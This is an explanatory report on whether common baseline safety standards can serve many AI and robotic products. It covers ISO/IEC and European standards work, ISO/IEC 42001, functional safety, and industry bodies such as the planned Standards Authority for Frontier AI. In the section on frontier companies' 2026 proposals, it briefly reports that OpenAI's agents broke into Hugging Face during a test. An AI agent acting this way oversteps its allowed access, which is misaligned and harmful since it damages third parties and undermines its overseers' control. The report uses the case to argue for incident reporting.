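# Whether one set of baseline safety standards can serve many AI and robotic products

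## What is a safety standard, and what can be reused?

A safety standard is a published document in which engineers, manufacturers, regulators and other interested people set out how to keep a product's dangers within acceptable limits. Standards exist for plugs, lifts, toys and factory machines, and standards bodies have begun to write them for artificial intelligence (AI). They save work because a committee works out once how to deal with a danger, and every later maker can use the answer. Makers of AI systems and makers of robots face many of the same dangers, which led to the idea of a shared baseline, a minimum set of safety requirements that would apply by default to many different products. Whether that could work depends largely on whether makers want to reuse a requirement, a test method or a finished test result, because a result is much harder to carry over to another product than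 a requirement.

### Standards, laws, policies and principles

The motorised doors of a passenger lift can close on somebody's arm. A parliament may pass a law that requires makers to sell only safe lifts and punishes those who do not. A standards committee specifies how hard the doors may push, how to measure the push, and what must happen when the doors meet an obstacle. The maker may also have its own policy, perhaps that a second engineer inspects every door, and can drop this policy without asking anyone. All of these rules may rest on an ethical principle, for instance that nobody should trade passengers' safety for speed. This principle is a reason to care about the doors, but an inspector could not measure a door against it.

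Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a *standard* (2013) as a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". In joint comments to the US government, the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) used the word more loosely, to also include industry guidelines of best practice. This looser sense is more practical for AI, where industry groups write rules that many products follow.

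Companies are free to ignore a standard unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. CEN and CENELEC's *European Standardization*, an overview by two of the European standards bodies, states that nobody has a legal duty to apply their standards. Even so, companies can face legal pressure to follow standards. Legislators often write a particular technical standard into a law, as NIST's *Documentary Standards* points out for American states. In the European Union (EU), products that follow certain standards are legally presumed to meet the law, which is called a presumption of conformity. Makers who don't follow those standards must prove themselves that their products comply, according to EU-OSHA's *European standards*, a guide from the EU's workplace safety agency.

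The difference between a principle and a standard is easiest to see in AI. One principle of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calls for AI systems that are "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". Few people would object to this, but it is hard to test whether a system complies. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that even a legal duty to manage risk stays a general principle until someone breaks it down into tasks, documents and checks that an auditor can follow. For an AI system that triggers actions through other software, these might include a log of the tools it called, with the settings and result of each call.

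### Who writes standards, and with what authority

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are worldwide federations of national bodies. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology and ISO covers nearly everything else, though the two often publish together. Committees of experts draft the standards and member countries vote on them, with one vote per country at IEC. Neither organisation can force companies to follow its standards.

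In Europe, national bodies have less freedom to set their own standards. European Union (2012) legislation names three organisations that adopt European standards: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which works mainly on telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC have 43 national members in 34 countries. Each member must adopt every European Standard as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requested about 30% of these European Standards.

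NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US federal agency and has no member countries. It issues few standards and mostly publishes voluntary guidance. Private non-profit organisations write most American standards by consensus. NIST influences standards through its expertise. By its own count, nearly 570 of its technical staff take part in more than 300 standards organisations, and its Cybersecurity Framework became the basis of an ISO/IEC standard.

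### Hazard, harm and tolerable risk

Committees need a common vocabulary before they can borrow from one another. ISO and IEC's guide for people who draft standards, *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014), supplies one. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. If a closing lift door breaks someone's wrist, the door is the hazard and the broken wrist is the harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are, how often the dangerous event occurs, and how well people can avoid or limit the harm. Identical lift doors can therefore carry different risks in a hospital and an office, because patients may be slower than clerks to pull an arm away.

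ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society", and safety as freedom from any risk above that level. ISO/IEC say it is a mistake to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, so they prefer the label "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". The vocabulary is still in use, and IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements Guide 51 for settings where people and machines reduce risk together.

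These definitions put some limits on reuse. Employers can train workers and make them wear protective equipment, which is seldom possible in a home, so the same machine may pose a tolerable risk in a factory and an intolerable one in a kitchen. Reuse also depends on who assesses the risk. Guide 51 allows a committee either to assess specific, known hazards itself, so that the maker can use its conclusions, or to give the maker only a procedure for doing the assessment.

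### How far a standard reaches, and what it contains

A horizontal standard applies across sectors and product types. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A sector standard, also called a vertical standard, covers one industry or product type. One example is the standard for autonomous vehicles that the American safety company Underwriters Laboratories was preparing in 2019.

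Standards differ in content as well as reach. A process standard specifies how an organisation must work. ISO/IEC 42001 is one example, and the three research groups that wrote to NIST in 2019 proposed a checklist that would be another. Before putting a system into operation, researchers would record what it should do, how they had made it robust and how they would check it. A performance standard specifies a measurable result. Guide 51 recommends this form where possible, and gives the example of a mobile machine that must stop within a set number of metres from 20 km/h, however its brakes work.

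AI has performance standards of this kind, at least for narrow functions. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for secure sign-in, covers software that recognises a face, fingerprint, eye or voice. Accredited laboratories measure the false accept rate, the share of false identity claims that the system accepts, and the false reject rate, the share of true claims that it rejects. A committee sets the limits and can revise them. A draft of April 2017 put the false reject limit at 3%, and the Alliance raised it to 5% in 2020.

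For AI in general, such numbers are much harder to share. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a horizontal AI standard can require risk management, documentation and families of tests, but cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would leave the numbers to profiles, which adapt the general framework to one sector, technology or use. A hospital profile might take the general tests of how a model performs on unfamiliar data and add a minimum share of sick patients that it must detect. A railway profile could use the same tests with quite different limits. Their argument rests on examples rather than a survey, though it is hard to think of one error rate that would suit both a shop's chatbot and a railway. If they are right, a shared baseline for AI would consist mostly of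 procedures and test methods, and each sector would still have to set its own thresholds.

### The three levels of machinery standards

Machine makers have long used this division of labour. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report for designers, sets out the three levels of their standards.

| Level | Subject | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | Principles for all machines | ISO 12100, on risk assessment and risk reduction |
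| Type B | One safety aspect or one safeguard, across many machines | Safety distances, noise, surface temperature; guards, two-hand controls |
| Type C | One kind of machine, or a group of similar machines | Industrial robots |

Because machines vary so much, a type C standard may depart from a type B standard, and when it does, the type C standard takes precedence. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) also gives type C standards precedence over type A standards.

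ISO recommends that a designer look first for a type C standard, the most specific level, and check that its scope fits the machine and that it deals with every significant hazard. If it passes both checks, the designer applies its protective measures and need not estimate those risks again. Suppose a maker mounts a robot arm on a moving base, but the type C standard covers only fixed arms. The maker must then go back to ISO 12100 for the hazards that the movement adds, carry out a full risk assessment and look for type B standards that help reduce the risk. Finally, the maker documents the process.

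The standard that covers the most machines leaves the maker the most work. ISO 12100 applies to every machine but provides only a method. A type C standard can provide a finished judgement because it draws on knowledge of how a particular kind of machine works, how people use it in practice and what accidents it has caused. That knowledge may not exist yet for a new kind of machine. Guide 51 also warns that the absence of past incidents does not necessarily imply a low risk.

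### Reusing a requirement, a test or a result

Someone still has to check that a product meets the standard. This is conformity assessment, which Electropedia defines as the demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. It includes testing, inspection and certification. The maker, the customer or an independent body can do it. The trade, including the British standards body BSI, calls them first, second and third parties respectively.

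Reuse can mean three different things. Requirement reuse applies the same rule to more than one product, test reuse applies the same test method, and evidence reuse applies the same finished test result. For example, a laboratory may have tested and certified a face-matching component in a phone, and a second company may want to build that component into a terminal beside the lift of an apartment block, so that only residents can use the lift.

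The requirement is easy to reuse. Limiting false accepts and false rejects makes sense for the terminal too, although the company may want different limits, because a rejected phone owner can enter a passcode but someone rejected at the terminal may be stuck in the lobby. The test method can also be reused. The FIDO Alliance relies on ISO/IEC methods for biometric testing, and since 2024 it has applied a common set of procedures to two different uses, unlocking a device and comparing a selfie with the photograph on an identity document.

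The phone's test result is harder to reuse. The terminal has a different camera, at a different height, in worse light, and people walk past it carrying shopping, all of which can affect error rates. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), NIST attributed the low error rates it had measured to mostly excellent photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. A good score on such photographs is weak evidence of how the component will perform in a lobby, even if nobody made a mistake in the test. The laboratory tested the component together with the phone's camera, and the second company has kept only the component.

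Certifiers write rules for reusing evidence when a component goes into another product. The FIDO Alliance (2024) policy requires the vendor of a biometric component to explain in advance which hardware and software changes other products may need, and the laboratory to confirm that these will not affect performance. The certificate then carries over to products that need only those changes. Any hardware change that affects biometric performance requires a new certification, as does any software change that comes with a new sensor. If the sensor stays the same and only the matching software changes, the old result no longer holds, but the laboratory may rerun the test on its original recordings, provided that the vendor has never received them.

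Evidence is easier to reuse when the same product is sold in another country than it would be for the lift terminal, even within one city. ISO's account of conformity assessment describes mutual recognition agreements, under which countries formally accept the results of each other's testing and certification. IEC runs schemes on this principle and, in its profile on the Geneva Internet Platform, refers to "one-time testing of products globally".

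Deciding whether the terminal is a good idea takes a separate ethics review, in which people judge, case by case, whether anyone should build or use a particular system, and on what terms. They might ask who the "human in control" is and how that person can intervene, a question from the European Commission's expert group on AI that the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity recommended to NIST in 2019. They might also ask whether a landlord should be collecting tenants' facial data at all. That objection could remain even if the terminal met every limit on false accepts, and it doesn't clearly fit Guide 51's definition of harm, which covers health, property and the environment.

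## Who has proposed common AI safety standards?

Standards researchers, a coalition of technology companies, roboticists and the largest AI developers have proposed safety standards that many AI products could share. Most proposals cover methods, such as how to assess a risk, what to record and how to report a test, and leave others to decide how safe a product must be. They differ more in what would make a company follow them. European standards are backed by a law, while the companies' own schemes would depend on customers, insurers and voluntary promises.

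### Common methods, separate limits

In February 2026, Bisconti and Galisai published a layered model based on shared methods and sector-specific thresholds. Under its horizontal standards, a provider would declare its system's purpose, operating conditions and foreseeable misuse. It would then list the hazards and match each one to a safeguard, and each safeguard to a test. The reports would go into a portfolio with the same templates and index for every product, so an assessor who had checked a chatbot would know where to look in the file for a train controller.

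The horizontal standards would also contain "hooks", places where a profile can add its own limits. One hook might cover calibration, which is whether a system that reports 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. The horizontal standard would specify how to measure calibration, and a clinical profile could then require good calibration in each of several demographic groups.

A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is already drafting Europe's AI standards, so it would be the natural choice to write the baseline standards that apply across products. Companies would have a strong reason to follow them, because products that meet a standard the EU has formally accepted are presumed to comply with its AI Act.

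Bisconti and Galisai argue that no threshold can hold across sectors because AI is usually one part of a larger system. A program that predicts when a pump will fail does little harm by itself. The danger depends on whether operators believe its warnings, how they reschedule maintenance, and whether repeated false alarms lead them to ignore it. Two factories could install the same program, with the same error rate, and face different risks, so even they might need different limits.

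A possible counterexample is a rule that an authorised person must always be able to stop the system. This seems as sensible for a factory robot as for an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as browsers, code and accounts. Bisconti and Galisai would probably agree, since they put human oversight, including controls for overriding the system, in the horizontal layer. But the rule sets no time limit, and adding one, such as "stop within one second", would make it a bad rule for most of these systems. A robot arm can usually cut its power at once, but a drone that cut its motors would fall on anyone below, and a car that stopped suddenly in the fast lane might cause a crash. An agent that stopped halfway through reorganising a company's files might leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. "Reach a safe state" works for all of these systems,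 but only because each sector still has to decide which state is safe and how quickly the system must reach it.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly when something goes wrong. It defines four levels of reliability, each of which allows about a tenth as many dangerous failures as the level below. The designer determines which level is needed based on the risk. A horizontal standard can therefore contain thresholds, as long as people who know the specific use choose among them. Such a scale would be harder to apply to AI, because the same model can give different results from one test run to the next.

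A weakness of the layered model is that a maker in a sector without a profile would have a full set of procedures but no pass mark, much like the maker of a new kind of machine that no type C standard covers. For such cases, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing the system in stages, starting with a few users, and monitoring for early signs of harm. They also warn that the sector authority and the digital technology authority might each assume the other was responsible for a particular check.

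### The Appia Foundation: passing evidence down the supply chain

Under the layered model, somebody still has to write detailed tests and decide who can rely on the results. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation in June to do this. Its thirteen initial members include the AI developers Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the industrial equipment makers Siemens, Omron and Mitsubishi Electric. Nemko, which tests and certifies products, and Armilla AI, which works on insuring AI risks, have also joined.

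Appia would build two layers of more detailed specifications on the standards of ISO and IEC, which it does not plan to replace. The Requirements and Guidance layer presumably turns a general duty into specific criteria for a model, system, application or process. The Assessment Enablement layer would help assessors check those criteria. Together, the layers would supply test criteria, evaluation guidelines and a classification of components.

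Both layers would consist of modules. A company would first identify its role in the supply chain, the component it makes and the laws that apply to it. It would then choose the relevant modules and show that it conforms to them. If the company supplies a model to other firms, it would pass its evidence to them, and they would assess only what remained. This evidence reuse is the hardest of the three kinds of reuse.

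In a hypothetical case, one company sells a language model and another builds it into a robot that fetches things for care home residents. The table shows how the two companies might divide the work.

| Subject | Evidence that could pass to the robot maker | What the robot maker would have to test |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The supplier's records of where the data came from | Any recordings of residents that the maker used to adapt the model |
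| Security | Checks on the supplier's own servers | The robot's network connection and user accounts |
| Dangerous requests | How often this version of the model refused them in a text conversation | Whether the model still refuses when it can drive the robot and open doors |
| Understanding speech | Error rates on a published set of recordings | Error rates in a noisy dining room, with residents who speak quietly |
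| Stopping | Probably none | Whether a carer can stop the robot, even if the model is slow or offline |

The robot maker would save a good deal of work on the training data and the supplier's servers, which it could hardly have inspected anyway. It would save much less work on the hazards most likely to injure a resident, because these arise from how the model interacts with the motors, the building and the people, and the supplier has seen none of them.

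The robot maker would need to know exactly what the supplier had tested to decide which results it could rely on. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says an evaluation of an advanced model should disclose the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks made on the results. If the supplier's evaluators gave the model no tools, their results are weak evidence about a robot with an arm. When the supplier replaces the model with a new version, the old report no longer describes the model in the robot. Bisconti and Galisai propose that providers define in advance which changes require a new evaluation, and a robot maker could write a similar rule into its contract with the supplier.

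Appia issued a white paper at its launch and intends to publish its specifications later. They would be voluntary, but the Linux Foundation says that companies already ask for evidence of trustworthy AI in contracts and when choosing suppliers. Armilla AI's chief executive expects shared criteria to help insurers price AI risks. A supplier without this evidence might then lose customers or pay more for insurance. Such commercial pressure can be effective, but it rewards suppliers only for what the modules measure, and the members who help write the modules include companies that would be assessed against them. OpenAI's answer is that third parties should check conformity. This would help with dishonest or careless reports, but an independent laboratory can't do much about a module that leaves out an important hazard.

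### A shared recorder and a shared way to fail

Roboticists have proposed sharing something smaller, a single safety function for many different machines. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots should have an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. In 2022, with Anouk van Maris and Pericle Salvini, they published a draft open standard for one, intended for social robots, which interact with people in roles such as companion or guide. The recorder could be a device or software. It would securely store the robot's sensor readings, motor actions and control decisions so that investigators could reconstruct an accident or a near miss.

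The draft is free to read, and following it is voluntary. Its authors offered it for discussion and hoped that designers, operators and investigators would come to use it. Investigators might benefit most, because with one data format for all robots they would not have to learn a new one after each accident. Bisconti and Galisai proposed something similar for AI software. Their tamper-evident logs, with synchronised clocks, would record a system's inputs, outputs, tool calls and model version. For systems that identify people by their faces from a distance, the log would also name the person who confirmed each match.

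A log format is a good candidate for a shared baseline because it largely avoids the threshold problem. A railway and a care home can record events in the same way even if they tolerate different numbers of errors. But a recorder helps only after something has gone wrong, and only if somebody investigates. In a care home, it might also capture residents in their bedrooms. The standard could specify how to store such recordings securely, but deciding whether to make them would still require an ethics review.

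In 2024, the engineers' association IEEE published IEEE 7009, a standard on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. A fail-safe mechanism brings a system to a safe condition when part of it breaks down. The standard describes methods and tools for developing these mechanisms and procedures for measuring a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong. As with the levels of IEC 61508, different industries can use the same scale but set different requirements. A hospital might require a stronger result from a robot that lifts patients than from one that mops an empty corridor.

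Volunteers from industry and universities write IEEE's standards. IEEE sells most of them but has made several in the same family as IEEE 7009 free to read. Like most standards, IEEE 7009 is voluntary. Test methods can also be shared, as the EU-funded COVR project did by publishing free protocols for testing robots that work close to people.

### What the frontier companies proposed in 2026

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, made their own proposals in September 2026. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (21 September) called for common measurements, common protocols for reporting incidents, and a mechanism to make national and international standards fit together. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead. Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026) that the request also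 covered AI systems that improve themselves.

During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident suggests why common reporting rules might be useful. California officials said it did not reach the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public has learned of recent incidents only through outside researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had breached, and AI firms that chose to disclose them. A shared protocol could at least settle which events count as incidents and what a report must contain. It would need a threshold that holds across products, but this seems easier to agree on than an error rate because it only determines when a company must report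 an incident.

In a policy statement the same month, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules rather than relying on voluntary standards alone. The rules would depend on what a model can do and would include common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. OpenAI also wanted shared measures of progress towards AI that builds better AI.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of thresholds before continuing. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified where the first threshold would lie or what evidence would pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more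 capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Competing companies would find these details the hardest to agree on.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned their own body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

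Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a standards body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised the president against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, reported that by 24 September the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

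Li Jia (李佳) gives the fullest account of the authority's tasks in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of The Information's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. A centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. Li does not mention whether the public could read the standards.

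Rival companies object that the largest developers would be writing rules for everyone else. Cohere's chief executive accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said the real dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these companies, so it has its own interest in the matter, but the concern is reasonable. The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Li reports that the standards would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open models at first, but could later, as their models improved. These developers might then face rules they had little part in writing. If the tests were expensive, they would also burden a small developer more than Google.

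Other critics doubt that companies will police themselves. Stan reports that Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI. The same three companies and Microsoft had earlier founded another safety group, the Frontier Model Forum. A person who had worked with it told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new organisation.

Supporters reply that government may not do the job any better. In the opinion article *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argued for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator under White House control. Hassabis had defended industry funding because large-scale tests need a lot of computing power and highly paid specialists. According to Li, the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the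 government went any further.

These replies make a fair case for a body outside government, but a weaker one for a body that answers only to its founders. FINRA is a weaker precedent than it first appears, because American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. A firm that FINRA expels can lose its business. The planned AI authority would start without government oversight, and its founders had not said what it could do to a company that broke the rules or declined to join.

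The White House and leading AI companies agreed a voluntary Joint Commitment, which Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) described as a path towards self-regulation. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute set out plans to develop best practice with companies. This could later inform formal standards, but the institute said it did not seek to impose requirements.

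American officials then set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The Standards Authority, which was meant to certify these auditors, might not open until 2027, so some companies may have to choose their auditors before it exists. Without a common standard, an auditor would have to rely largely on each company's own policies, and its findings would be hard to compare with those of other companies' auditors.

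Members of Congress have also drafted three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model is released, and the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

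## What have ISO and IEC published for AI?

ISO and IEC have published more than forty documents on AI, most of which contain definitions, methods or guidance. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001. Companies can be certified to it, but certification covers how a company manages its AI work and is little evidence that a particular product is safe. Engineers who want AI to perform a safety function, such as stopping a machine before it hits someone, can consult a published report, but the requirements for using AI this way were still in draft in mid-2026.

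### The joint committee and its procedure

Most of these documents come from SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, the committee through which ISO and IEC work jointly on information technology. JTC 1 proposed the subcommittee in 2017, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018. It writes AI standards and advises other committees that cover products that may contain AI. ISO gives its committees for lifts, railways and robots access to SC 42's documents, so they can build on a common text. By September 2025, SC 42 had 49 voting member countries, 26 observers and more than 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

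A standard starts as a proposal, and the member countries vote on whether to take it up. If they accept it, a working group writes a draft and asks the committee for comments. All national bodies then vote on a revised draft, and usually again on a final draft. Under long-standing rules, a draft needs the support of two thirds of the committee's voting members and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. ISO, IEC and JTC 1 each had their own supplements to the shared rules. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Newsletter No.10 (Q2 2026)* (2026) announced a single edition to replace them all from 5 October 2026.

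Some documents go through a shorter approval process. A technical specification can contain requirements but needs fewer votes, because its subject is still developing. A publicly available specification (PAS) is published quickly to meet an urgent need. A technical report contains only information, with no requirements for a product to meet.

New projects typically get 18, 24 or 36 months, according to ISO's *New work items* (2026), but they can take longer. SC 42 approved the project for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), and the standard came out in December 2023. The functional safety report, TR 5469, took from April 2020 to January 2024.

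AI can change a great deal in that time. SC 42's vocabulary standard came out in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) planned to publish an amendment on 26 October 2026 on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The amendment was still a draft in June 2026.

SC 42 had 6 published documents in December 2020 and 40 in September 2025. ISO's June 2026 list has 43, with 49 more in development. Six of the 49 were at the final vote or already in publication, so the total was probably close to 50 by December. Those six include standards on logging and human oversight, which Bisconti and Galisai would put in a shared baseline.

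### A common vocabulary, with exceptions

ISO/IEC 22989 defines the terms that the other documents use. It defines an AI system broadly, as an engineered system that produces outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. It also names the roles around a system, including the provider who offers it, the customer who uses it and the subject it affects. In 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make this standard free to read. ISO sells most of its standards, so free access would especially help small companies.

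Even so, the standards don't all define AI the same way. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on automated driving, found that SC 42's standards on risk management and the AI life cycle follow the broad definition, while ISO/PAS 8800, the AI specification for road vehicles, defines an AI system more narrowly as a part of the vehicle that uses one or more AI models. A car maker might therefore list a piece of software as AI in its company-wide register but leave it out of the safety work for the car.

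"Risk" also has two meanings. ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and this effect can be good. Functional safety uses the narrower definition in Guide 51, which concerns only harm. If a shop's chatbot promises a refund that the shop doesn't owe, that is a risk in the first sense but hardly in the second. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the report known as TR 5469, gives both definitions and then uses only the second.

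ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts the general risk management process in ISO 31000 to AI. A company decides what it wants to protect and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each problem is, compares the results with its limits, and decides what to do about them. It repeats this as the system changes. Annexes list common sources of AI risk and show where each step fits in a system's life cycle. The standard is guidance, and each company sets its own limits, so two companies could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

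### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 turns much of this into requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that the standard has the same structure as ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. A company that already follows either can reuse its routines for keeping documents, training staff and auditing itself.

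The requirements follow a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. The company first decides which activities and AI systems the management system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and give named people responsibility for it. The company assesses its risks and chooses measures to deal with them. If a system could have a large impact on individuals, groups or society, the company must also assess that impact, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on how. It must carry out its plans, keep records, check the results through internal audits and management reviews, and correct any problems.

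An annex contains 38 controls, grouped under nine objectives. They deal with:

- policies
- responsibilities within the organisation
- resources, such as staff and computing power
- the impact of AI systems on people
- the life cycle of a system, from design to operation
- data
- information for users and others
- responsible use
- suppliers and customers

The controls are broad. One requires the company to document how it tests its systems but lets it choose the tests and pass marks. The company can leave out a control if it explains why in a statement of applicability. Other annexes give advice on carrying out the controls and list sources of risk, such as model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as real-world conditions change from those reflected in its training data.

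### One company with two products

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers customers' questions for online shops and a triage tool that helps hospital nurses decide which patients to treat first. It wants one management system for both.

| Subject | Work done once | Work done for each product |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | AI policy, staff training, a way to raise concerns | A person in charge of each product; for triage, also a clinical adviser |
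| Risk | The steps of the assessment and the form for recording it | The list of hazards, and the decision on which risks to accept |
| Impact on people | The template | Chatbot: customers who write poorly in the shop's language. Triage: patients whose symptoms the tool underrates |
| Data | Rules for recording where data came from | The records themselves, and checks that the data suit the use |
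| Testing | Rules on who may approve a release | Chatbot: wrong answers about refunds. Triage: urgent patients ranked as able to wait |
| Monitoring | One system for reporting incidents | Chatbot: a weekly look at complaints. Triage: an immediate alert to a clinician |
| Audit | The yearly programme and management review | A sample of each product's records |

The company would do most of the administrative work only once, but it would have to repeat most of the safety work for the second product. Some of the shared work may also not suit both products. For example, if the chatbot team wrote the scale for rating harm, its worst category might be a lost customer, and that scale would be no use for a tool that can delay treatment for a heart attack.

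The triage tool may also have to meet medical device law, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover. In 2025, SC 42 and ISO's health informatics committee were planning two more specific documents: a risk management framework for healthcare software that is not a medical device, and criteria for judging whether a hospital is ready to use AI in patient care. Until such documents exist, the company has to work out for itself how its general AI procedures fit with the medical rules.

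### What an auditor checks and a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, requires certification bodies to have the specialised knowledge to judge how a company manages AI. In a typical certification, auditors first read the company's documents, then interview staff and check a sample of records. They return each year and repeat the full audit after three years.

For the triage tool, an auditor might ask whether the team followed the company's own risk method, who approved the latest release, and what happened after a nurse reported a bad ranking. The auditor would not normally run hundreds of patient cases through the tool and count the mistakes. A company with careful records could therefore get a certificate despite a poorly chosen pass mark, although a good auditor should ask how the company chose it.

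Buyers should also check the certificate's scope. The company could put only its chatbot department under the management system, and the certificate would then not cover triage, even if the same logo appeared on both brochures.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 is not a technical specification for individual AI systems, so a certificate does not automatically mean that a company complies with the EU's AI Act. The European bodies turned to a separate text, EN 18286, for the quality management that the Act requires. The paper contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that assessors use to examine a single AI application. They collect evidence on its fairness, reliability, transparency, data protection and other properties, and use it to argue that the application is trustworthy. This assessment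 is closer to what a hospital would want to know, but the company would have to repeat it for each product.

ISO and IEC may eventually offer something similar. In February 2026, SC 42 members received a proposal for a standard on checking an AI system's functional correctness, roughly whether it gives the right results. On the proposed 36-month timetable, the standard would be published in about 2029. SC 42 is also drafting ISO/IEC 42007, a guide for people who design certification schemes for AI systems.

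### Why machine learning doesn't fit IEC 61508

Functional safety standards do deal with products, and in much more detail. *AI at work* (2021) explains that the standards for machinery and the process industry derive from IEC 61508.

IEC 61508 distinguishes two kinds of failure. A relay may fail at random as it wears out, and engineers can estimate how often. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in the specification, the design or the code, and it will fail again whenever the same conditions recur. Engineers cannot easily estimate a failure rate for a mistake they haven't found, so they rely on a disciplined development process, which depends on being able to specify what the software must do. They write that specification, give each hazard a specific countermeasure, and trace every requirement through to the code and a test.

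A packaging robot might need to stop when a person comes too close. With a light curtain, a row of beams across the entrance, the specification is short: if anything breaks a beam, cut the power. TR 5469 describes several ways the usual methods fail if the maker replaces the curtain with a camera and a machine learning model trained on thousands of pictures of people.

The training pictures take the place of a written specification. If none of them shows a person kneeling, the model may fail to recognise one, and a reviewer has no written list of requirements in which to notice the gap. The engineers could add pictures of kneeling people, but retraining might make the model worse at recognising people who carry boxes. In ordinary software, they could usually check each countermeasure separately. In a trained model, fixing one hazard can invalidate the evidence for another, so evidence is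 difficult to reuse even between two versions of the same product.

Neural networks are also harder to test than ordinary software. The parts of an ordinary program roughly correspond to the parts of the problem, so testers can work through both, but no part of a neural network corresponds neatly to a concept such as "kneeling". A model that passes every test may also get worse later, for instance when a factory changes its lighting or uniforms.

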